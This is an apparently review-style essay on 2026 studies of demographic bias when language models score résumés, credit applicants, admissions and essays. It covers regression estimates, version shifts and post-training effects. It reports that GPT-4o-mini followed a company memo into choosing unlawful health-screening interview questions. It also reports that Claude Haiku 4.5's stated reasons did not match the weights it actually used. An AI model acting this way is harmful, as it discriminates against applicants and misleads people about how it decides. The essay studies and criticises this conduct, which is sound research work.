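Comparing pairs of résumés shows whether a qualification changes a model's choice, and a regression can estimate how many points each attribute adds to a score. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) estimated these weights for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which their employer, the freelance marketplace Malt, uses on its platform.

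They created 10,800 profiles of French software developers by combining different names, skills, pay rates and other attributes, then matched each profile with 16 projects. The model estimated the chance of hiring for all 172,800 combinations on a scale of 0 to 10. Because the attributes varied independently, experienced developers were no more likely than inexperienced ones to have a particular name or degree. The researchers then fitted

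score = *α* + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *ε*,

where *α* is the score of a European man who matches the project perfectly, each *x* records a departure from that profile, *β* is the number of points the departure adds or removes, and *ε* is what remains unexplained. This simple sum accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

| Difference from the reference profile | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
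| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| Clearly different skills | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work when the project is on site | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of master's | −0.06 |
| Female name | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Arabic male name | +0.001 (not significant) |

On average, gender and ethnicity had almost no effect. The researchers also added interaction terms to the regression so that an attribute could have a different weight in each group.

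An Arabic man who matched the project perfectly scored 0.026 points lower than an otherwise identical European man. If both had too little experience, the Arabic man's penalty was 0.071 points smaller, so he scored 0.045 points higher. If both instead lacked a reputation on the platform, his penalty was 0.068 points larger, so he scored 0.094 points lower. These differences cancelled out across all the profiles. Women also faced some stricter and some more lenient standards. For example, they lost more points for charging too little but fewer for lacking experience.

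Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates only partly support their conclusion that minority candidates are penalized more for weaknesses in their profiles. Arabic men lost less than European men for inexperience and for clearly different skills. The effects are also tiny. The 0.094-point gap is about 7% of the standard deviation of the scores and one twenty-fourth of the penalty for too little experience, so it would matter only between candidates with very close scores.

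However, close contests are common in rankings. When the researchers asked the model to rank three profiles instead of scoring each one separately, names and education had more influence relative to the other attributes. The lack of an average gender effect also didn't extend to copywriting, where most of the platform's freelancers are women. In that occupation, female names significantly lowered scores and Arabic names slightly raised them.

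### Adopting a lender's standards

An employer or lender may want a model to follow its existing policy, but that policy can be discriminatory. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) tested what happens in that case, using a method called the Contextualized Alignment Lens Model (CALM). They used 1,000 credit decisions from a German dataset published in 1994, with 20 facts about each applicant.

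CALM first fits a regression to the lender's decisions to estimate how much weight each fact had. It then does the same for a model's decisions on the same applicants. The two sets of weights, **b**ₗ for the lender and **b**ₘ for the model, are compared by their cosine similarity:

cos *θ* = (**b**ₗ · **b**ₘ) ÷ (|**b**ₗ| |**b**ₘ|).

A value of 1 means the model and the lender gave the facts the same relative weights, 0 means their weights were unrelated, and −1 means they were opposite. Finally, the researchers put the lender's policy in the prompt, describing each fact as a strong, moderate or weak indicator, and had the model decide again.

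The five models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 2025, and GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano from 2026. The table shows their average weights.

| Fact about the applicant | Without the lender's policy | With the lender's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Checking account | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Length of loan | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Amount of loan | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.08 | 0.07 |
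| Foreign-worker status | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The lender's weights were 0.16 for sex and marital status and 0.13 for foreign-worker status. The models became more like the lender in how they used ordinary financial facts, but not in how they used these protected attributes. The weights are relative, so relying more on the checking account automatically lowers the others somewhat. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the models didn't adopt the lender's reliance on protected attributes than that they reduced their own.

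The models' statements about their weights were a poor guide to their estimated weights. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, but the estimated weight it gave that status was only 0.03 when it had the lender's policy. The mismatch is less striking if the labels came from the run without the policy, where the estimated weight was 0.15, slightly above the lender's.

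No model came close to reproducing the lender's policy as a whole. Even with the policy in the prompt, no cosine similarity was above 0.21. On a balanced set of 600 applicants, the models initially agreed with the lender in only 44% to 54% of cases, while the regression on the lender's decisions agreed in 71.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 approved only 33 of these applicants (5.5%), so the estimates of its weights are probably imprecise.

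Weller and Barkett can't tell whether the models avoided the protected attributes because they were trained against discrimination or because they failed to adopt much of the policy. A second experiment, on decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, shows that some of these models can adopt a policy from a prompt. Adding a description of the court's past priorities to the prompt raised Claude Haiku 4.5's cosine similarity from −0.06 to about 0.63, and GPT-5.4-nano's from −0.21 to about 0.70. But the court's priorities may have been easier to follow because they match published legal principles.

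Other models have followed discriminatory instructions from an organisation. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) had 18 models choose 25 interview questions from a list of 200, 50 of them unlawful under US employment rules. When given only the job details, no model chose more than 6.6% unlawful questions on average. When a memo added that the company's insurer required candidates without pre-existing health conditions, the share rose to 41.7% for GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, but was only 2.9% for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.6% for GPT-5.4, both from 2026. Choosing at random would have given 25%, so GPT-4o-mini was favouring the questions that the memo called for.

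GPT-5.4-mini largely avoided improper criteria in both studies, which suggests that its behaviour in the credit test was not just a failure to understand the policy. But the tasks differ greatly, since one lists sex and nationality among many risk indicators and the other explicitly requires health information.

### When background is a legitimate criterion

All these tests require researchers to decide first which facts are relevant, and researchers disagree about this. Castleman and colleagues treat a degree as a qualification, while Hoffmann and colleagues group education with gender and ethnicity as a social characteristic. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) count education and experience as legitimate reasons for a difference in scores, but names and addresses as improper stand-ins for race or gender. They acknowledge that these categories could change with the country or the job.

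Their method divides the total effect of gender or race into three parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through names and addresses.

If men's longer work histories raise their average score by 2 points and their names lower it by 2, the total effect is zero, but the model is still responding to names. Yu and colleagues tested seven models from 2023 to 2025 on résumés based on US population statistics, covering 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute. In 53 combinations, both qualifications and stand-ins for the protected attribute, such as names, had a significant effect. Direct effects, which the analysis attributed to neither, are harder to interpret. They appeared in 49 of the 80 combinations in which the résumé neither stated nor pictured the applicant's gender or race, even though a model could infer these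 only from details such as the name. The analysis combined rare categories into larger groups, so it may have counted some of the effect of individual names as direct.

Deciding which facts are relevant is harder in college admissions. Many US colleges use holistic review, which considers an applicant's circumstances along with grades and activities. A student who earned good test scores with little money for tutoring may have more potential than the scores suggest. A college may also want to admit more students from poor families as a goal in itself. In either case, family background can be a proper reason to change a decision.

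*'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025) had four small open models from 2024 (Qwen2, Mistral v0.3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) decide whether to admit each of 30,000 invented applicants to one of 60 real US colleges. A profile could signal hardship directly by showing that the applicant was eligible for an application fee waiver or would be the first in the family to attend college.

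The researchers report odds ratios, which show how much a fact about an applicant multiplies the odds of admission. An odds ratio of 3 raises a 20% chance to about 43%. Moving up one fifth in academic performance multiplied the odds by 2.45 to 3.83, depending on the model and prompt. Eligibility for a fee waiver multiplied them by 1.86 to 5.87 when the prompt gave only a range for the college's acceptance rate. A waiver therefore helped less than moving up two fifths in academic performance. Applicants who would be the first in their family to attend college had a similar advantage. These results exclude Llama 3.1, which rejected almost everyone.

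Less direct signs of wealth had little effect. Moving up one quintile in neighbourhood income had an odds ratio of 1.03 to 1.08, and private-school applicants had a slight advantage. The models therefore favoured applicants who were clearly labelled as facing hardship, but also slightly favoured those from richer areas.

The researchers also had the models explain their decisions, using a tenth as many prompts. According to the paper's abstract, this strengthened the preference for poorer applicants, but in the paper's regression, the odds ratios for fee waivers and first-generation status generally became smaller. The abstract's claim fits the narrower finding that the models often changed rejections to admissions for poorer applicants when they had to explain themselves. The regression is better evidence of the overall preference because it includes all the decisions, not just the ones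 that changed.

In this study, the models' explanations matched the estimated weights fairly well. First-generation status appeared in 66.8% of a sample of explanations and fee waivers in 43.9%, compared with 10.6% for school type and 5.1% for neighbourhood. But the models often counted the absence of hardship against an applicant, even one with strong grades. Nghiem and colleagues argue that this is too rigid for holistic review, which is supposed to weigh each person's circumstances individually. They note that colleges usually list first-generation status as something they only consider, while rating academic record as important or very important.

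Whether the preference for poorer applicants was an error depends on the college's policy, but the prompts described only how selective the college was. Favouring these applicants could be a proper use of holistic review at one college and break the rules at another. Researchers could test whether models follow the policy by giving them the same profiles under one policy that counts hardship and another that excludes it. Under the second policy, a model should give no weight to a fee waiver but still give weight to academic performance.

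## Whether differences between models last, and how they are explained

In the four-condition essay experiment, ChatGPT-4o seemed more sensitive to the rubric and DeepSeek-V2 to demographic cues. A teacher could use this difference to choose between models only if it persisted after the next update, with another prompt and for another class. Studies from 2026 have tested all three changes, and many of the differences they found between models did not persist.

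### When a new version replaces the old one

Developers regularly replace a model with a newer version, while the schools and employers that use it keep the same prompt and rubric. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The proposals came from submissions to machine-learning conferences, so human reviewers had already rated how sound they were.

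Zhang and Yang write a judge's score for a proposal *x* as

*s*(*x*) = *g*(**w** · **z**(*x*) + *b*),

where **z**(*x*) holds the judge's assessments on criteria such as soundness and novelty, **w** holds the weight of each criterion, *b* is the judge's general leniency, and *g* turns the total into a score. If an update changes only *b*, all the scores move in the same direction and a simple conversion can correct them. If it changes **w**, some proposals swap places, which no conversion of the old scores can reproduce. If *g* becomes flat, nearly every proposal gets the same score.

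The table shows the change in average score, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean the new version is more lenient. "Separation" is the gap between the scores of sound and flawed proposals, also in standard deviations.

| Replacement | Change in average score | Separation, old to new | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | +0.33 | 1.88 to 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | −0.11 (not significant) | 1.00 to 3.92 | 39% |
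| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | +0.45 | 0.73 to 0.24 | 59% |

Some proposals would have entered or left the top 30% even if the old version had scored them again. Switching to the new version raised the rate of such changes by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

Gemma 4 scored the weakest third of the proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did and the strongest third 0.43 higher, a pattern not visible in the averages. It also separated sound from flawed proposals much better, so it seems to have become more discerning rather than stricter.

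Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were specific to each one. A judge whose scores vary so little would pass almost any bias test. The problem depended on the prompt and the task. Paraphrasing the prompt restored some variation in the scores, and the same model could still distinguish good code reviews from bad ones.

Newer versions were sometimes harsher and sometimes more lenient. GPT-5.5 scored the proposals 0.73 standard deviations lower than GPT-5.4 did, while the newer Qwen model scored them higher than its predecessor did. Zhang and Yang didn't include demographic cues, but in the interview decisions that Gao and colleagues collected, Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured women far less than Claude 3 Haiku did, which suggests that demographic preferences can change between versions too.

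### The same models at three universities

Corsi and colleagues kept the model versions fixed and varied the university and the prompt. The table shows agreement with human markers, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, when each model used the prompt that had worked best for it in a trial on other assignments.

| Judge model | Cambridge | Manchester Metropolitan | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.609 | 0.282 | 0.345 |
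| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.493 | 0.334 | 0.409 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.484 | 0.318 | 0.378 |

GPT-5.4 agreed best with the markers at Cambridge and worst at the other two universities. A department that chose it because of the Cambridge result could have made the wrong choice.

The trial covered 27 prompts, which combined three levels of rubric detail, three kinds of information about typical marks and three scoring methods. Gemini's typical error varied by 3.3 marks between its best and worst prompts, Claude's by 1.2 and GPT-5.4's by 0.7. Of the three factors, the rubric affected Gemini's accuracy most, and the scoring method affected Claude's most. Gemini was the model most sensitive to the rubric in this test, but a full rubric usually made it less accurate.

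Even that pattern did not hold at every university. Gemini did best overall with a prompt that had no rubric, but at Cambridge it did best with the full rubric. Corsi and colleagues ranked the 27 prompts separately at each university. For the same model, correlations between the universities' rankings ranged from −0.61 to 0.53, with a median near zero. Chance probably explains part of this variation, since the Cambridge ranking was based on only 27 assignments.

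A prompt can change a model's marks without much effect on its overall accuracy. When the prompt included the share of earlier students who received each grade, GPT-5.4 lowered its marks by an average of 0.90, but its average error changed by only 0.01. Some marks moved closer to the human mark and others moved further away.

The models' shared faults were more stable than the differences between them. At all three universities, every model marked weak assignments too high and strong ones too low. When human markers placed two assignments 10 marks apart, the models placed them only 2.5 to 3 marks apart on average. The models' errors also correlated with one another at 0.74 to 0.78 after the researchers accounted for the human mark, so averaging the three models did not reliably improve on the best single one.

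Small samples make rankings of models even less reliable. In *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring*, Jiao, Song and Lee (2026) compared ten models, from ChatGPT 3.5 to DeepSeek R1, with expert markers. The results favoured ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the researchers declined to rank the models because the sample of essays was too small.

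### When a new wording reorders the groups

Demographic effects can be just as unstable. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2025 and 2026 on advice about pay and prices for Indian technology workers. In each prompt, the user described a job or qualification and usually stated one personal fact, such as caste, religion, gender, disability or home region. The user then asked what salary, raise, counter-offer or freelance price to expect or propose. The 39,150 prompts were in English and in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

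For two prompts that differed only in the personal fact, the researchers calculated

gap = |*a* − *b*| ÷ ((*a* + *b*) ÷ 2),

where *a* and *b* are the amounts the model suggested. Suggestions of 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 rupees have a gap of about 9.5%. The average across all the models was 20.2%.

Nair and colleagues also asked each question in two or three wordings, ranked the groups by the amounts they received under each wording, and compared the rankings. The last column gives the lowest correlation between wordings, averaged over the tasks and kinds of personal fact. A value of 1 would mean the ranking never changed.

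| Model | Average gap, both languages | Agreement between wordings, English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.1% | 0.61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.8% | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 0.53 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13.5% | 0.33 |
| GLM 5.1 | 18.5% | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.5% | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.7% | 0.03 |
| Sarvam 105B | 37.9% | −0.08 |

DeepSeek V3.2 and Sarvam 105B had the largest gaps between groups, but when the wording changed, they ranked the groups in an almost unrelated order. Their gaps look more like noise than a stable preference. Running identical prompts repeatedly would show how much is noise. A smaller gap can do more harm if it always disadvantages the same people. Claude Opus 4.7 had moderate gaps but ranked the groups more consistently across prompts than any other model.

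Which model is least biased also depends on the measure. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest average gap, but Claude Haiku 4.5 had fewer gaps above 10% (19.3% of English comparisons, against 25.2% for Gemini). The average gap also varied with language, rising from 26.7% in English to 38.7% in Hinglish for DeepSeek but falling from 14.3% to 9.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Some effects were more consistent. Across several models and tasks, people who said they had no disability received higher figures than people who mentioned an intellectual disability. Models also often advised freelancers to charge customers from a large city more than customers from a village, though a freelancer might set different prices because of what each customer can afford.

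These results are for advice rather than grading or hiring. Other tests of demographic cues have included newer models. Vohra and Ravikiran tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* tested GPT-6.1 Sol, and both found little or no effect of names or other cues. Most findings that a model favours one group come from the 2024 and 2025 generations of models.

### Whether size explains the differences

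A larger model might apply a rubric better and be less influenced by a name. In *RupeeBias*, GPT-5.4 had a smaller average gap than GPT-5.4-mini (19.0% versus 28.5%), but Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost equal gaps. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, because developers may also train the smaller model differently, and the two Claude models come from different generations.

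Model size can't explain two of the changes between versions in Zhang and Yang's study. Qwen 3.6 and Mistral Small 3.2 are the same size as the versions they replaced, but one became more lenient and the other stopped distinguishing between most proposals.

Size also doesn't explain which groups models prefer. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on hiring decisions. Those with published sizes ranged from 3 billion to 235 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). All 20 post-trained models favoured women, and 18 of them favoured Black candidates. Size may still affect how strong or noisy such preferences are.

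### Rubric criteria inside base models

A base model has been through pretraining but not post-training. If base models already treat a rubric's criteria as separate, instruction tuning may only teach them to answer in the right form. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) looked for this separation in 25 small base models with up to 10.3 billion parameters, using 75 responses to BESTEP, a Taiwanese test of academic English.

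The researchers first recorded each model's activations at the point where it would write a score, and used them to train a simple formula to predict the human score. At the best layer of each model, the formula explained an average of 77% of the variation in human scores for essays, 63% for emails and 43% for short answers. After a correction for picking the best layer, the essay result beat chance in all 25 models and the short-answer result in only nine. Information about quality is therefore present before instruction tuning, at least for longer texts.

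Next, the researchers had Llama 3.3 worsen good responses on one criterion at a time. They averaged the difference between the activations for the original and worsened versions to get a direction for each criterion, much as Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and gender. In the emails and essays, these directions were partly separate.

The last test was whether these directions worked as separate controls. If a model scores grammar separately, adding its grammar direction should raise the score of an essay with damaged grammar more than adding its vocabulary direction does. But the matching direction raised scores by only 0.0074 points more than a mismatched one, which was less than 2% of its effect. Among the quarter of directions the researchers measured most reliably, the advantage was only about 8%. Adding the direction for almost any criterion raised the overall score, as if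 they all acted on a single control for quality.

A good overall impression can similarly lead human markers to raise every separate mark, so the models may have learned this from people. The models were also weak markers, with a median correlation of 0.41 between their scores and human scores. However, the seven models that agreed best with people showed the same lack of separate control.

Huang and colleagues gave every model the same grading prompt, so their study doesn't show whether a base model would respond to a changed rubric. They also tested no post-trained models, so the study can't show whether instruction tuning makes the controls more separate.

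Hiring studies show that post-training makes models respond more to relevant facts. In Wang and colleagues' regressions, qualifications and demographic labels together explained almost none of the base models' choices, but the measure of fit, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose to 0.29 for the post-trained models. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) found that the match between an applicant and a job explained 9.3% of the variation in base models' decisions and 16.5% after post-training. Both studies measured the use of qualifications, which is related to following a rubric but is a different skill.

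### Base and post-trained versions in hiring

Wang and colleagues compared ten matched pairs of base and post-trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. They wrote résumés for 177 occupations and added a block that stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status. Each model read two résumés and had to answer "1" or "2", without the option of a tie.

The table gives each label's effect on the log odds that the model picks a candidate. The values follow from the changes and percentage increases the paper reports.

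| Comparison | Base models | Post-trained models | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman rather than man | +0.026 | +0.127 | 5.0 times |
| Black rather than white | +0.019 | +0.096 | 5.1 times |
| Disabled rather than not disabled | −0.035 | −0.088 | 2.5 times |
| Qualifications | – | – | 3.4 to 4.5 times |

These numbers mean that a woman would win against an equally qualified man about 50.6% of the time before post-training and 53.2% after it.

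The last row complicates the paper's conclusion that post-training amplifies the role of identity. Base models chose almost at random, and making choices less random increases every effect in this kind of regression. If post-training had done only that, all the effects would have grown by the same factor. Relative to qualifications, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.5, and the penalty for disability shrank. The preferences became stronger in absolute terms, but much of the fivefold growth may have come from the models learning to do the task.

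Bone and colleagues also compared ten base models with their post-trained versions, but used less direct cues. Names suggested race and gender, and graduation dates suggested an age of 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. The models chose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. The table shows the average effect on an applicant's chance of selection, in percentage points.

| Applicant | Base models | Post-trained models |
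|---|---|---|
| Black rather than white name | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| Female rather than male name | +2.0 | +3.1 |
| Older rather than younger | −2.1 | −5.7 |

About two-thirds of the preference for women was there before post-training. The change in racial gaps after post-training came almost entirely from two models. The base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 favoured white names by 7.1 and 6.5 points, and their post-trained versions had gaps of one point or less. Without these two models, the average shift was close to zero.

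This may only look like a correction of bias, because the base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 may simply have written whichever name was more common in their training text. The models answered by writing the chosen applicant's name, and these two base versions hardly responded to qualifications. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by having models answer with a number.

The effect of age was more consistent. The penalty for older applicants grew in eight of the ten models, and it also grew when the models rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10.

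Post-training also made the models' decisions agree much more, mainly because the models responded to the same qualifications. Agreement in their demographic preferences rose a little. The share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models tended to reject rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and reached 20.1% for older applicants. An applicant who does badly with one company's model is therefore more likely to do badly with another's.

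### One family, stage by stage

The Olmo 3 models can help show which stage of post-training caused a difference in behavior, because the Allen Institute for AI released a version after each stage, along with the training data. Comparing only a base model with its finished version can't show this. The first stage is instruction tuning. The second trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse responses, and the third uses reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

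Bone and colleagues repeated their hiring test on these versions. The effects are again in percentage points.

| Applicant | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black rather than white name | +2.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Female rather than male name | +2.6 | +2.6 | +2.3 | +2.4 |
| Older rather than younger | −5.1 | −10.1 | −9.4 | −9.3 |

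Nearly all the change came with instruction tuning, which removed a small advantage for Black applicants, left the advantage for women unchanged, and doubled the penalty for age. It also produced the largest improvement in the use of qualifications.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, ran a different test on a smaller Olmo 3 model. They had the model at each stage of training write stories about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying the workers' gender, and used another model to classify each character as male or female. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after instruction tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning.

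The base model could not follow instructions, so the researchers gave it the opening of a story to continue instead of the prompt they gave all the later versions. This difference makes the rise after instruction tuning less certain. The further increases among the later versions may be due to chance, because the uncertainty ranges for their odds ratios overlap widely.

Instruction tuning made female characters more common in the stories but did not change how often models chose applicants with women's names for an interview in the hiring test. A model's fiction is therefore a poor guide to how it evaluates applicants.

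### Pretraining data

The ten base models that Bone and colleagues tested differed even though none had undergone post-training. The race effects ranged from about 7 points in favour of white names to 4 points in favour of Black names. Pretraining data could cause such differences, but so could the models' architecture or the frequency of particular names.

Base models with stronger preferences did not clearly have stronger ones after post-training, as we would expect if pretraining fixed a model's preferences. The correlations between base and post-trained versions, calculated from the paper's rounded effects, are about 0.2 for race and 0.4 for both gender and age. With ten models, none of these is distinguishable from zero.

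Other studies give pretraining a larger role. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), cited by Bone and colleagues, traced models' biases mainly to pretraining and less to instruction tuning, but they studied errors of reasoning rather than race or gender. Thaler and colleagues (2026), cited by Gadhia and colleagues, followed links between gender and occupation from an earlier Olmo model's pretraining data into the model's writing, where the links became stronger.

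Neither study tested how models judge people. In a controlled test, researchers would train two models the same way on different pretraining data and have both score the same applicants.

### The case for overcorrection

The overcorrection argument is based on the direction of bias in recent results. Most models released since 2024 slightly favoured Black or female applicants in Gao and colleagues' interview test, and Castleman and colleagues found similar preferences. *Biases in the Blind Spot* tested six models, mostly from 2025, on three tasks. All 22 gender biases it detected favoured women, and all 21 biases by race or ethnicity favoured minorities.

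Wang and colleagues cite a review of field experiments in which employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white ones. A model that only copied human employers should also favor white applicants, so supporters of the overcorrection hypothesis suspect that post-training against prejudice causes the opposite pattern in models.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* proposes two tests of the idea. The first compares a base model with its post-trained version. The second checks whether models favour women in typically male jobs as well as typically female ones, since an ordinary stereotype should favour women for nursing jobs but not for engineering jobs.

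Wang and colleagues did both, and their results mostly fit overcorrection. Post-training strengthened the preferences for women and Black candidates, and its effects were largely uniform across occupations, although the advantage for women was larger in better-paid ones. Bone and colleagues' results fit less well, because much of the preference for women was already in the base models and the average shift for race depended on two of them.

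The results for disability and age are also a problem for the hypothesis. Law and company policy commonly protect disabled and older people from discrimination, yet post-training increased the penalties for both. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training data neglected disability. In the 110,295 safety examples they examined from Olmo 3's instruction-tuning data, gender appeared in 5.8%, race in 5.1% and disability in 4.6%. The difference was larger among examples that argued for a group's equality, with 34% fewer for disability than for gender and 40% fewer than for race.

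This explanation is plausible, but it is based on a comparison of only three groups in one dataset, and the safety examples make up just 5% of the instruction-tuning data. Gadhia and colleagues searched the whole dataset and found that female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, while most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. Neither count explains why the model wrote about so many more women afterwards. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to remove or add the equality examples, train the model again and repeat the hiring test.

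### Other explanations for the same preferences

A model might favour a group because it interprets the same qualifications differently for different groups. An employer who believes that women face more obstacles may take a woman's strong record as a sign of greater ability. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that post-training more than tripled the extra credit that women and Black candidates received for general skills. When a résumé listed no work experience, and so no evidence of those skills, post-training instead introduced a penalty for women, Black and disabled candidates.

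If the models followed a simple rule of favouring women, they would give women the same bonus with or without that evidence. Post-training could still have taught the models to make this inference, so the finding is better evidence of how the preference works than of where it came from.

The test design may also produce part of the preference. Wang and colleagues stated race and gender outright and did not allow ties, both of which can enlarge an effect. Bone and colleagues used names and found smaller changes. For Olmo 3, instruction tuning removed the preference for Black names and left the one for women's names unchanged, yet the post-trained Olmo models favoured women when Wang and colleagues stated the candidate's gender. Models may have learned to respond more strongly to the word "female" in a résumé than to a name like Emily.

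Nobody has tested these explanations against each other by showing models the same matched pairs with names and with stated demographic labels, both with and without the option of a tie. If a preference appeared only when labels were stated and the model had to pick one candidate, it would be weak evidence about ordinary hiring, where most applicants give a name rather than a label and an employer can interview both candidates.

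### Whether post-training removes associations or hides them

Training can change what a model writes without erasing what it associates with a group. In the stories Gadhia and colleagues studied, women became more common overall, but carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be female, and secretaries and nurses the most likely. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the expertise that models display when a prompt mentions a demographic group. Instruction tuning generally raised expertise scores but left the groups in much the same order. There were exceptions, such as Gemma 2 9B, which scored lower in white contexts after tuning.

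Both results fit the idea that post-training adds a general shift on top of older associations. Those associations remain visible in what the model writes, so the results don't show that it is concealing anything.

Wang and colleagues changed one label on a résumé, such as "male" to "female", and measured how far the change pushed Olmo 3's activations towards choosing that candidate. The base and post-trained versions barely differed in the early layers. By the last layer, post-training had shifted the effect of a Black label by 0.44 and of a female label by 0.27 in the candidate's favour, and the effect of a disability label by 0.08 against the candidate. Post-training therefore changed how the model used the labels in its decision but did not make it ignore them.

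A model that had stopped using the labels would show no effect in either direction. Karvonen and Marks came closer to that by editing activations, but they made the edits after training. The comparisons of base and post-trained models show that post-training as a whole can change demographic preferences, but not which examples or rewards are responsible. To find that out, researchers need experiments that change one part of the training and keep the rest the same.

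## How reward models and reinforcement learning affect demographic sensitivity

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested reinforcement learning separately from the rest of post-training. They trained copies of one small model with different rewards, then compared how each copy responded to Black and white people and to women and men.

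The researchers first fine-tuned the small model, Qwen3-4B-Base (2025), on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never mentioned a person. The resulting model treated the groups very similarly but wasn't very helpful. If its bias grew later, reinforcement learning must have either created new bias or brought out associations from pretraining.

### What a reward model learns from preferences

When developers train a reward model on preferences between two responses, they usually minimise the Bradley–Terry loss,

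loss = −log *σ*(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)),

where *x* is the prompt, *y*⁺ is the preferred response, *y*⁻ is the rejected one and *r* is the reward. The function *σ* turns the difference in rewards into a probability that the preferred response wins.

Suppose the two responses get rewards of 3 and 1. The difference is 2, the probability is about 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the reward model adds 10 to the reward of every response to this prompt, the rewards become 13 and 11, but the difference is still 2, so the probability and the loss stay the same. Training therefore doesn't require the reward model to put different prompts on a common scale. If a comment on a white girl's essay gets a reward of 7 and a comment on a Black girl's essay gets 6, the first comment isn't necessarily better.

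### Why GRPO never compares the two prompts

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method of reinforcement learning, doesn't need a common scale. The model writes several responses to one prompt (16 in Demir and colleagues' experiment), and the reward model scores them. The program then standardises each reward within the group:

training reward = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

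Training makes responses with positive values more likely and responses with negative values less likely.

To see how this affects a counterfactual pair, suppose a model comments on the bus essay twice, once with the note "The writer is a white girl" and once with "The writer is a Black girl". For each prompt, it writes a list of problems and a few lines of encouragement. The rewards in this example are invented.

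| Comment | Reward, white girl | Standardised | Reward, Black girl | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of problems | 7 | +1 | 4 | −1 |
| Encouragement | 5 | −1 | 6 | +1 |

The average reward is 6 for the white girl and 5 for the Black girl. Standardising the rewards within each prompt removes that difference but keeps the ranking of the comments, which is reversed between the two girls. The model therefore learns to list problems for the white girl and to encourage the Black girl, and no step of the calculation compares what the two girls received.

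A reward model like this one could produce the pattern that Tan, Phalen and Demszky found in comments on real essays, but nobody has traced those comments to such a model.

### How a real reward model responded to race and gender

Demir and colleagues tested the reward model they used for training, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. They took pairs of prompts in which race or gender shouldn't affect the answer, such as a request for cooking instructions, and had the starting model write 16 responses to each prompt. They kept only the responses with no racial or gendered words, so that the reward model could score the same text under both prompts.

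| Change in the prompt | Average change in reward | Share of responses with a higher reward | Change for responses written to the white or male prompt | Change for responses written to the Black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White instead of Black | +0.243 | 69.0% | +0.331 | +0.153 |
| Male instead of female | +0.236 | 73.8% | +0.379 | +0.088 |

The same response usually got a higher reward under the white or male prompt, which looks like the opposite of overcorrection. We can't predict from this which group the trained model will favour, because GRPO cancels any extra reward that all the responses to a prompt share.

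The last two columns matter more for training. A response gained more from the white prompt if the model had written it for a white person. Half the difference between the two columns, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, is a bonus for matching a response to its own prompt. Demir and colleagues conclude that GRPO rewards the model for tailoring its responses to each demographic group. But a bonus that was equal for every response in a GRPO group would also cancel, so their conclusion holds only if more closely tailored responses get a larger bonus. That is plausible, but these averages don't show it directly.

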